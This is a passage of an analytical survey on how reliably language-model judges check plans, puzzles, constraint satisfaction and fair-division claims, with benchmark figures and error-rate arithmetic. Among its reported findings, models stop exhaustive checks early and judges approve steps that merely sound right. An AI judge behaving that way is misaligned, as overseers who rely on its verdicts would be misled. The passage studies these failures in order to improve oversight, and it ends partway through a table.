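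The problem with this argument is that $N^2 d$ is roughly the number of operations needed to produce one token. A judge that writes 10,000 tokens runs 10,000 passes, and by Merrill and Sabharwal's result, a long enough chain of passes can solve every problem in P, including those that need $n^3$ or $n^{10}$ steps. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, though they offer this as an intuition. Their first reason is that each pass still does the same limited amount of computation, but a computer's processor also does only a little work per tick and completes long calculations by repeating. Their better reason is that the number of tokens a model may write is far too small for many tasks, such as writing out $10^{17}$ routes.

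The step from solving to checking doesn't hold in general either. Sudoku is one exception. Another is matrix multiplication, one of Sikka and Sikka's own examples, which can be checked with a shortcut discovered by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. His method checks a claimed product $C$ of two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ by comparing $A(Br)$ with $Cr$ for a random list $r$ of zeros and ones. This takes about $n^2$ operations, while schoolbook multiplication takes about $n^3$. A wrong product passes with probability at most one half, so twenty repetitions leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the error. The shortest-tour example avoids such shortcuts only because Sikka and Sikka stipulate that the judge may not use bounds or heuristics.

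The theorem also doesn't cover a judge that calls a tool. Such a judge needs only enough computation to write a short program and read its output, because the interpreter runs the program.

With reasoning of polynomial length, a language model can solve exactly the problems in P, and checking Pareto optimality is coNP-complete. Unless P equals NP, no judge can settle every Pareto claim with reasoning of that length. Programs that run in polynomial time have the same limit, so it isn't a reason to prefer code. Code has the advantage because its steps take little compute and almost never go wrong.

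### Slips in a long calculation

Sinha and colleagues tested how often models make mistakes when they already have the right method. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or recall from training. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they answered without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

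Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. The researchers replaced a chosen share of the earlier totals in the conversation with wrong ones, and accuracy at turn 100 fell as this share rose. Larger models did no better. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which reason at length before each answer, were unaffected even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because they work out each turn afresh without referring to their earlier answers.

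The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single error ruins the result, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If a model's error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. A small improvement on short tests can therefore mean a large one on long tasks.

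The same arithmetic applies to an exhaustive Pareto check. With three people and ten items, a judge has to work out three values for each of 59,049 divisions, or 177,147 values in all. If it makes one error per 100,000 steps, the chance of getting through without any is

$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{177{,}147} \approx e^{-1.77} \approx 0.17.$$

At one error per million steps, the chance is 84%. GPT-5's score on the addition task corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps, and at that rate the chance is less than one in 70 million.

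This calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. But the experiments with wrong totals show that one mistake can make the next more likely. When errors cluster this way, more runs are error-free than if errors occurred independently at the same average rate, but the runs with errors contain more of them.

It also assumes that the judge never corrects itself. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show how much difference correction can make. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made them all without an error. Each move went to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which saw only the strategy,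 the previous move and the current position. The system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, and it discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were often wrong.

The reason this works is that voting shrinks errors very quickly when they are independent. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with one wrong answer, it gets $k$ votes ahead first with probability

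$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

If a model makes one error per thousand steps, voting with $k = 3$ reduces the failure rate to about one step in a billion, and all million steps succeed 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of success is effectively zero. Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one at each step. That is why it helped so little for the small judge that Yang and colleagues sampled five times, which was right on fewer than half of its items. Somebody must also divide the task into small steps beforehand, which for a Pareto check is most of the work of writing a program.

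The calculation is also irrelevant when the item-by-item proof applies. At the same error rate of one per 100,000 steps, that proof goes wrong only about once in 10,000 attempts.

Even when the judge needs the full search, it can make an error and still reach the right verdict. Suppose exactly one division dominates the proposal. The judge will wrongly approve the proposal only if it makes an error in one of the three values for that division, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. An error elsewhere usually changes nothing, and if it produces a false witness, rechecking three values exposes it. In a running total, by contrast, one wrong addition makes every later total wrong. For the Pareto check, the 17% figure therefore overstates the risk of a wrong verdict from a judge that completes the search, and the more serious risk is that the judge gives up before finishing.

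### Stopping before the search is finished

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, and used a simulator to check every move. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

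The paper drew strong criticism, notably from Lawsen (2025) in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. In its River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat without leaving an actor among other people's agents. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, yet the simulator had marked models wrong for not solving it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general condition that a boat for $k$ people is enough if $k$ is at least 4 or there are at most $2k - 1$ pairs. Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases in a revised version and replied that models already fail with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

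Lawsen's other objection was that long solutions run into output limits, but this explains less than it seems to. Lawsen estimated that a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks, and most models failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. However, Lawsen also noted that some models stopped deliberately, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the 32,767 moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were few trials.

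Shojaee and colleagues object to tools because they want to study the models' own reasoning, but an overseer who only needs the right verdict has no such reason to avoid tools. Models could write the procedure far more reliably than they could carry it out, which is the useful finding for oversight. A judge that examines forty of 59,049 divisions and then writes "no other division does better" has likewise stopped before finishing the procedure, and its approval depends on how plausible the claim looks.

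### Approval because it sounds right

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested how often judges accept a plausible step that doesn't follow. They took 450 maths solutions from PRM800K in which people had marked every step correct. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it sounded natural but no longer followed, for instance by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". Three judges saw the earlier steps and had to say whether the altered step followed from them. They also judged the original steps.

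| Judge | Altered steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3% | 11.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 10.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.3% | 29.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted the fewest bad steps, largely because it rejected so many steps, good and bad. Youden's J, which accounts for both accepting bad steps and rejecting good ones, is 0.82 for o4-mini, 0.71 for GPT-4.1 and 0.65 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

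Mittal and Arike also read o4-mini's explanations. When it wrongly accepted a step, it used phrases such as "directly follows" and "a valid next step". When it caught the error, it wrote that the step "does not follow" or "contradicts prior context". They take this to suggest that the judge relies on plausibility when it doesn't verify a step. The wording is weak evidence, because any judge that accepts a step will say it follows, whether or not it checked. A fairer test would compare the explanations for wrong acceptances with those for correct ones.

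Mathematical symbols made up an average of 24% of the text in the altered steps that o4-mini caught, compared with 14% in those it missed. It caught changes to a single number or operator more easily than rewordings that altered more of the sentence, and words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute" were common in the errors it missed. This fits the idea that a judge verifies a step when there is something definite to calculate and otherwise goes by how the sentence sounds. Another possible explanation is that some of the reworded steps were not clearly wrong, since Mittal and Arike acknowledge that their quality varied.

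Judges also overrated reasoning with gaps in it. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges still gave the solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness. GPT-4.1, which could see the original solution and the list of missing steps, gave them 2.17. Those reference scores come from a model, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Still, this leniency matters for formal objectives, because a proof of Pareto optimality that skips the hard alternatives can read as smoothly as a complete one. An error may seem even more natural to a judge that would have made the same one, since judges tend to favour solutions like their own.

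### Conditions joined wrongly or lost

Most formal objectives combine several conditions. Suppose a judge checks each of a plan's twenty constraints with 99% accuracy, and its errors are independent. It will wrongly reject a valid plan about 18% of the time, because a false alarm on any one constraint is enough to reject it. If the plan breaks one constraint, the judge will accept it less than 1% of the time, because it would have to miss that particular violation.

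C2-Faith found that o4-mini judged less reliably when it had to check many steps at once. It rejected a correct step 10.4% of the time when asked about that step alone, but reported a faulty step 40.4% of the time when asked to find any in a whole correct solution. It also missed more real errors, recognising 92% of the altered steps when asked about each one directly but picking out the altered step in only 68% of the full solutions. Asking about one condition at a time therefore seems better than asking for a single overall verdict.

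The twenty-constraint calculation depends on the judge looking at every constraint. Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, assume that models often don't. They use a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together and the bat costs \$1.00 more than the ball. A model that attends only to the total may answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost only 90 cents more. The correct answer is 5 cents. Wu and Yao propose giving the model a candidate answer, even an arbitrary one such as \$1, and asking it to check that answer before solving the problem. If the ball cost \$1, the bat would cost \$2 and the total would be \$3, so the model has to write out both conditions to see what is wrong.

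This prompt improved accuracy on maths problems for models of many sizes. It also cut the errors of a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro by about 30% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gains don't prove that ignored constraints were the problem, because models given the prompt also wrote 20% to 50% more text, and the extra reasoning alone may have helped. Still, a judge always has a candidate, and substituting it into each condition takes little work.

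A judge may consider every condition and still combine them incorrectly, for instance by treating "someone gains" as "everyone gains". Some designs therefore use a program to combine the conditions.

Long records make it easier to overlook a condition. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) has judges assess the individual steps of AI agents that use tools. A common failure was missing a factual error or broken rule that was small or buried in a long text. On the longest quarter of the records, judges' ability to find the first error dropped more than their accuracy on individual steps. Judges that reasoned too much also made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct steps for breaking rules that nobody had set.

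Forgetting may not be the main problem. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long data analyses, attributes 52% of GPT-5.4's errors and 69% of Kimi K2.6's to the length of the task. Among these errors, failures to recall earlier information were less common than mistakes that spread from one step to the next, and a substantial share came from using the wrong version of the data. The agents were analyzing data rather than judging work, but a judge faces a similar difficulty. If a customer lowers a travel budget from \$500 to \$400 halfway through a conversation, a judge can remember both figures and still check the booking against the old one.

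### What stronger reasoning models have changed

Reasoning before answering has most clearly helped with step-by-step computation. DeepSeek-V3 failed at a handful of additions, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, managed more than a hundred. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, thinking also stopped earlier mistakes from causing new ones. In AgentProcessBench, a Gemini model without thinking became much less accurate on long records, while the version with thinking stayed relatively steady. There is less evidence that reasoning helps with plausible errors. The reasoning model o4-mini did better than GPT-4.1 on both kinds of error in C2-Faith, but this compares only one pair of models from early 2025, and o4-mini still accepted one in twelve altered steps.

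More recent models still get worse as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which each stage must trigger the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, as was Fable 5.1's when it ran in the coding tool Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra declined much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex, so the software around a model can make a large difference. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports that frontier models make substantial progress on its 77 long tasks but fail to complete most of them. Both benchmarks test models that carry out tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about judges. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, treats it as an open question whether reliability over long tasks scales at all.

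An exhaustive search takes the same number of steps however accurate each step is. Twenty items can be divided among three people in about 3.5 billion ways, too many for a judge reasoning in words to write out.

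## How accurate are judges at checking plans, puzzles and constraints?

A judge can check a finished plan without searching. It starts from the opening position, works out the effect of each action in turn, and confirms that the rules permit every action and that the final position meets the goal. Early tests of language models at this task used Blocksworld, a standard exercise in automated planning. A robot hand rearranges stacked blocks one at a time, and can only lift a block that has nothing on top of it. The program VAL checks such plans exactly.

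In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write a plan for each of 100 Blocksworld problems and then judge it in a separate call. If the judge found a fault, GPT-4 read the criticism and tried again, up to 15 times. The researchers then compared the judge's verdict on each final plan with VAL's.

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
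|---|---|---|
| 55 valid plans | 54 | 1 |
| 45 invalid plans | 38 | 7 |

The judge was right about 61 of the 100 plans. It accepted 92, of which 54 were valid, so its precision was about 59%. Since 55% of the final plans were valid, the judge's approval raised the probability that a plan was valid by less than four percentage points.

However, the table overstates how lenient the judge was, because it includes every accepted plan but leaves out any rejected plan that was followed by another attempt. The system produced an average of 3.48 plans per problem, or about 348 in all, so the judge must have rejected about 256. If nearly all of those were invalid, it accepted only about 13% of the invalid plans it saw. The true rate is between 13% and the 84% in the table. The precision of 59% is unaffected, because it is based on every plan the judge accepted.

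GPT-4 solved 40 of the problems with a single attempt, 55 when it judged its own answers, and 88 when VAL judged them. Some of the gain from 40 to 55 may come from having more attempts.

### GPT-4 on three kinds of puzzle

The same group extended the test to other puzzles in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024). In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but disguises the words, so a plan contains actions such as "succumb object a". A short program can check an answer to any of these. The table gives GPT-4's results as a judge, with precision calculated from the published counts.

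| Task | Share of answers correct | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 25% | 21% | 10% | 72% |
| Graph colouring | 24% | 96% | 7% | 17% |
| Blocksworld | 31% | 15% | 19% | 67% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 21% | 97% | 0.5% | 60% |

(The published accuracy for Blocksworld, 359 right out of 500, doesn't match these error counts, which would leave 412 right.)

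Graph colouring gave the worst result. GPT-4 accepted 30 of 500 colourings, and only 5 of those were correct, so an accepted colouring was less likely to be correct than one picked at random. Its overall accuracy was 72%, lower than the 76% it would have scored by rejecting everything. The graphs were small, and checking a colouring only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each connection. GPT-4's explanations often cited connections that didn't exist.

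GPT-4 recognised 131 of 155 valid plans in Blocksworld but only 3 of 103 in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same logic but disguised wording. This suggests that much of its success in Blocksworld depended on familiar wording.

In the Game of 24, GPT-4's verdicts sometimes contradicted its own arithmetic. Given only correct expressions, it calculated the value as 24 for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% as correct.

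Stechly and colleagues also measured how many of 100 problems GPT-4 could solve with different judges:

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as judge | Exact checker that names the first error | Exact checker, 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

On three of the four tasks, GPT-4 did worse when it judged its own answers than with no judge, because it rejected correct answers and its later attempts were often wrong. An exact checker never rejects a correct answer. In the last column, GPT-4 got no feedback and was given the same prompt until the checker accepted an answer. This preserved much of the gain from exact checking. On these tasks, correct verdicts helped more than detailed criticism. Naming the error made little difference except in Blocksworld,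 where GPT-4 solved 87 problems when told what the error was and 60 when told only that its answer was wrong.

In complexity theory, checking an answer to such problems is easier than finding one. The researchers argued that this should be irrelevant to language models if they do something closer to approximate retrieval than to computation. The Mystery Blocksworld result fits that view, but it comes from a single 2023 model, and results for other models are more mixed.

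### When is a judge's approval worth having?

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Three were formal tasks they generated: 3-SAT, Sudoku and matrix multiplication. The other six covered school and competition maths (GSM8K and AIME), common sense (CSQA) and subject knowledge (GPQA and two parts of MMLU). In the main comparison, 21 models judged their own answers and one another's. Each judge read the problem and the proposed answer, reasoned in writing, then judged the answer "correct" or "incorrect".

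Their main measure is verifier gain, the judge's precision minus the solver's own accuracy. It estimates the improvement when a system keeps generating answers, for as many attempts as it takes, until the judge accepts one. With $\theta$, $q_1$ and $q_0$ again standing for the share of correct answers, the judge's sensitivity and its specificity,

$$\text{gain} = \frac{q_1\theta}{q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)} - \theta.$$

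For GPT-4 on graph colouring, the gain works out at about minus 7 points.

The gain depends on the solver as well as the judge. In the first section's scoring example, the gain was 23 points when 10% of the answers were correct. With the same judge, it would be 32 points if half were correct, but only 8 if 90% were, because a strong solver leaves little to improve. Lu and colleagues tested the formula by running the full loop with 144 solver-judge pairs. Its predictions matched the real improvement more closely with ten attempts per problem than with three.

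Judges helped least when they checked their own answers, slightly more when they checked answers from models in the same family, and most when they checked answers from other families. For the newer reasoning models, self-checking gave almost no benefit. Better solvers were more accurate judges overall, but they were also more likely to accept a wrong answer from themselves or a model in the same family. Similarly, reasoning training raised the Qwen3 models' solving accuracy by 35 points but also made them accept more of their own wrong answers.

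To see whether similarity explained this, the researchers converted the solutions of 12 models into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how close the lists were for each pair of models. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. This is probably because a judge often solves the problem itself and compares results. If the solver drops a minus sign while multiplying two matrices, a similar judge may make the same mistake, get the same wrong matrix and accept the answer, while an unrelated judge will probably get a different matrix and notice the mismatch.

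Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain so little from judging themselves partly because they have already checked their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases don't prove that the models really checked their work. But if the models did, the remaining errors are ones they have already missed once.

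Similarity may not explain the whole difference. When a strong model judges other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, which make more mistakes than it does, and perhaps more obvious ones. The family labels are also rough, since the models labelled DeepSeek are versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Still, choosing a judge unlike the solver seems sensible under either explanation.

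The formal tasks didn't all benefit equally. Sudoku and 3-SAT gave some of the larger gains, along with the two maths benchmarks, while matrix multiplication and the knowledge questions gave less. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the work involved. A filled Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a matrix product means computing it again. (Freivalds's shortcut saves little on the 4 × 4 matrices in this test.)

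The problems were very small, though. The 3-SAT formulas had two to eight variables and two to eight clauses, and the Sudoku grids had only 12 blank cells. In the paper's example formula, all six clauses contain *d*, so setting *d* to true satisfies the whole formula. The researchers also discarded any response that hit the length limit without reaching an answer, which may have removed some harder cases. The results are good evidence about which judge to pair with which solver, but they don't show how well a judge would check a timetable with hundreds of constraints.

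### Newer judges on constraints and plans

*SEQUOR* tested judges on constraints taken from real conversations. These constraints governed the form or style of a reply, such as "Don't use any pronouns." The judges were much better at catching violations than GPT-4 had been.

| Judge | Right on answers that satisfy the constraint | Right on answers that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 84.9% | 98.1% |
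| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 87.9% | 98.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 98.6% |

All four judges were better at detecting violations than at confirming that an answer complied. But the violating answers came from models instructed to break the constraint, so many violations were probably blatant. A reply that avoids pronouns for nine sentences and uses one in the tenth would be a harder test. Some apparent false alarms may also have been correct, because the developers checked only some of the supposedly compliant answers by hand. And three of the four judges had helped select the constraints, which were limited to those on which they usually agreed.

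False alarms matter more when a reply must meet several constraints. The benchmark's judge, GPT-oss-120B, confirms a satisfied constraint 88.3% of the time. If its errors are independent, a reply that meets three constraints will pass all three checks only about 69% of the time. Judge errors may therefore explain some of the low scores under several constraints. The decline in scores over a conversation is harder to explain this way, because the same judge scored every turn.

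GPT-4o was still uneven at checking plans. *ProRAC* (2025) reports GPT-4o's scores on multiple-choice questions from ACPBench, a planning benchmark. The model scored between 80% and 100% in each of six settings when predicting the effects of actions. When validating a whole plan, it scored 90% or more in two settings and 40% or less in the other four. Every score is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten questions per setting, so the individual scores are weak evidence. The overall pattern is consistent with small errors adding up over a plan.

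Reasoning models have since improved on this. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on a harder version of ACPBench, with 130 plan-validation questions. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, answered 93.1% of them correctly by reasoning in writing, without running code. The average across the models was 46%, but scores rose with model size and with longer reasoning. It isn't obvious why working through the actions would help so much if models only retrieved similar plans from memory.

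Frontier models have also become much better at writing plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used VAL to check every plan, and found that the strongest now compete with specialised planning programs. This is evidence about solving rather than judging, but writing a long valid plan requires keeping track of the effects of actions, as does judging one.

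GPT-4's record in Blocksworld is therefore a poor guide to how a current reasoning model would judge a short plan, but a better guide to models that don't reason at length. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) deliberately used four older models of this kind, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each acted as an agent in a simulated world where a single forbidden action ended the run. In one version, a second call to the same model reviewed every proposed action before the agent could take it.

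This reviewer made almost no difference to safety. On tasks that had a solution, 67% of runs ended in a forbidden action without the reviewer and 66% with it. It rejected some proposals, but each rejection used up part of the agent's budget, and the share of runs that ran out of budget rose from 0.6% to 15%. The reviewer was the same model as the agent and couldn't look up the current state of the world, so it was unlikely to detect the agent's errors about that state.

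A judge's score on test cases can also be a poor guide to how the whole system performs. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a verifier that was right on all 42 of its test cases but still let errors through in use. In some failures, the model under test split the problem into the wrong parts, so the verifier checked the wrong questions. In others, the model made the error when combining the parts into a final answer, which the verifier never received.

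Judges have a clearer advantage over programs when nobody has fully written down the criterion. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, asked judges to find needless, contradictory or missing actions in records of people doing household tasks through a simulated robot. Human annotators had marked the faults. In a single pass, o4-mini found 80% of them, and 93% of the actions it flagged were real faults. DeepSeek-R1 found only 68%, but all of its flags were correct. A rule-based program found 22%, and 71% of its flags were correct. Whether picking up a plate is needless depends on what the person is trying to do, which is hard to capture in a rule. The judges had trouble with this too, and tended to miss cases where someone picked up an object long before using it.

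### Claims that no solution exists

When an agent reports that a task is impossible, for example that no delivery schedule meets every deadline, the judge has no solution to inspect. *Grading the Graders* points out that the most common verification methods, such as substituting an answer back into the problem, can confirm a proposed solution but can't prove that no solution was missed.

Ordinary accuracy scores can hide how badly models check constraints. When Zhang and colleagues gave 12 models random 3-SAT formulas, most called nearly all of them satisfiable, so they were almost always right on formulas with few clauses and almost always wrong on those with many.

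The researchers therefore built matched pairs, each containing an unsatisfiable formula and a copy made satisfiable by a small edit, such as changing *x* to *not x* in one clause. A solver confirmed both labels. There were 70 pairs at each size, and a model got credit only if it classified both formulas in a pair correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" is right half the time but scores zero on pairs, and one that guesses at random scores 25%.

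With 25 variables, GPT-5 got both formulas right in 79% of pairs. With 50 variables, it got both right in 35%, and only about a fifth of its runs finished. Models without reasoning training typically scored below 20% at 25 variables, even though their ordinary accuracy was around 50%. The prompt may have lowered their scores, because it told them to work step by step but to output only the final results.

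GPT-5's performance also depended on how the problem was presented. Its score on the 25-variable pairs fell from 79% to about 27% when the formulas were translated into equivalent problems about networks, in which the task is to choose a limited number of points that touch every connection. The translated problems are longer, which may account for some of the drop. On 2-SAT, where every clause has two parts and a fast method exists, GPT-5 remained reliable up to 50 variables.

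These models had to decide whether a solution existed rather than check a supplied one, as do models tested on *MathConstraint*, a benchmark by Pati, Li and colleagues (2026). Of its 329 combinatorial problems, 228 have a solution and 101 don't. A model must either give a solution, which a solver then checks, or say that none exists. Without tools, GPT-5.5 answered 66.9% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 51.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 42.6%. These scores understate the models' general ability, because the developers kept only problems that at least one frontier model had failed.

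Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far worse, and its results show why a judge should ask for a witness, which here means the solution itself. It correctly said that a solution existed for about 220 of the 228 solvable problems, but gave a valid one for only about 44 (counts calculated from the published percentages). It recognised only about 17 of the 101 impossible problems, so it seems to have answered "solvable" almost by default. Pati and colleagues ran it without extended thinking, so it had little chance to test its solutions before submitting them. GPT-5.5 was right about whether a solution existed 79% of the time, but always answering "solvable" would have scored 69%.

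The agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested had a similar bias. A small change, such as removing the only truck in the destination city, made some of the tasks impossible. The models recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts, or about 9%. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. A report of impossibility was therefore usually right, but an overseer could infer very little from its absence. The correct reports were also concentrated in the easiest cases. When the models planned everything in advance, 13 of their 22 correct reports came from a single task in which the robot could never pick anything up.

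Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.1% on validating plans, but 56.9% on questions about which situations some sequence of actions could reach and 6.9% on questions about which actions could ever become possible. Larger models and longer reasoning helped much less with these questions than with validation.

Part of this contrast arises because the models had to produce the answers themselves. When the questions required only a yes or no, as a judge's task often does, the models averaged about 71% on validating plans, 75% on reachable situations and 63% on possible actions. Guessing would score 50% in this format, which leaves less room for a difference to show. A correct yes or no also doesn't show whether the model had a sound reason for it.

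Evidence from outside the model helped only when it was correct. Qwen3.5-27B's score on that task rose from 56.9% to 70.0% when it received a complete and verified list of the reachable situations. When it received an altered list that supported a wrong answer, its accuracy was 23 points lower than with no list.

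## How accurate are judges on Pareto optimality, equilibria and fair division?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A researcher can ask a language model to play this game, compute its equilibrium, or recognise whether a given outcome has some property. Only the recognition task tests the model as a judge. For example, the outcome where both players defect is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. It isn't Pareto optimal, because both players would get 2 by cooperating. The other three outcomes are Pareto optimal.

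Tewolde and colleagues had six models play this game and three other social dilemmas. When nothing was added to encourage cooperation, the models defected throughout, as the equilibrium predicts. This doesn't show whether a model would recognise the result as Pareto dominated, because a player can know that both would gain by cooperating and still defect, since defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

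The test by Mancoridis and colleagues, described in the first section, measured recognition, but its error rates pool several game theory concepts and come from models that are now old. Most of the studies below had models play games or compute solutions instead, so they are less direct evidence about judges.

### Proposing the fairest division

Hosseini and Khanna asked four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the fairest division in ten small problems. Each problem had three to six goods to divide, and some also had money. They ran every model 100 times on each problem and compared the answers with those people gave in a 2007 study.

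The task was to choose the fairest division, but the prompt didn't define fairness. People often chose an equitable division, which makes the values people place on their own shares as equal as possible. The models rarely chose one unless it was also envy-free. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed envy-free divisions 51.1% of the time, compared with 43.8% for people.

This difference isn't an error by either group, because the two definitions can conflict. In the first section's example with three goods, one person can take the third good and the other the first, so that each values their own share at 35. That is equitable, but the first person would rather have the other's share, which is worth 45 to her.

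Other results look more like mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to give each person their favourite item and, where necessary, discard the rest. In the three-goods example, this rule produces the wasteful division that is envy-free but not Pareto optimal. On two problems with more goods, all the models except GPT-4o often proposed divisions with no clear fairness or efficiency property. When the researchers gave the models personas that cared about one notion of fairness, the models still didn't satisfy it consistently. These failures can't be explained by a different view of fairness, because the personas specified which one to satisfy. However, a model that fails to find a suitable division might still recognise one.

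When the researchers instead offered a menu of finished divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked equitable ones, which they had seldom proposed themselves. A model's proposals are therefore a poor guide to what it would approve. Choosing from a menu is also closer to judging, but the models were still asked which division was fairest, so their answers show what they preferred and not whether they could tell which options were envy-free.

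### A different view of fairness, or an error?

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge finished divisions. They told each model that it was one of four pirates sharing ten items, gave it a value between 1 and 50 for each item, and asked about the share it had received. Seven models, from the small Phi-4 to GPT-5.6 Terra, answered the same questions as 150 people, with about 1,500 answers per model.

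In one of the prompts, the ten items are worth \$236 to the model's pirate, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth \$73 together. The model must answer yes or no to whether this share is acceptable. The share is proportional, meaning that it is worth at least $1/n$ of the total to its recipient, because a quarter of \$236 is \$59. The prompt omits how the other three pirates divide the rest, so there is no way to determine whether the model's pirate would envy any of them. He would envy one who held the stone bust, the diamond and the radio, for example, because he values those at \$101. "Acceptable" could mean proportional, envy-free or something else.

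Ana and Ben's example can't show this difference. When two people divide everything between them, anyone who values their own share at half or more can't prefer the other share, so proportional and envy-free mean the same thing. With more people, every envy-free division is still proportional, but many proportional divisions leave someone envious. And because items often can't be split fairly under either definition, researchers also use weaker criteria:

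| Criterion | What each person's share must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | It is worth at least as much to them as anyone else's share |
| Proportionality | It is worth at least $1/n$ of the total |
| Envy-freeness up to one good | Any envy disappears if one item is removed from the other share |
| Maximin share | It is worth at least what they could guarantee by dividing the items into $n$ bundles and taking the worst |
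| Proportionality up to one good | It would reach $1/n$ of the total with one more item |

People and models ranked these criteria similarly, but most models were stricter. People accepted shares that met only one of the three weaker criteria about half the time. Models with advanced reasoning almost never accepted such shares, but they almost always accepted a share when the division was envy-free.

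The models matched individual people's answers between 55% and 67% of the time. Phi-4 had the highest rate, and GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model tested, had a rate of 61%. These figures measure agreement with people rather than accuracy, because a model that rejects a share meeting the maximin criterion may have calculated everything correctly but required a larger share. Han and colleagues point out that such strictness could lead a model negotiating on someone's behalf to refuse a deal that the person would have accepted.

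To find out which criterion the models were applying, the researchers had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, label the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4. The criterion depended mostly on the question:

| Question | Information shown | Most common basis for the answer |
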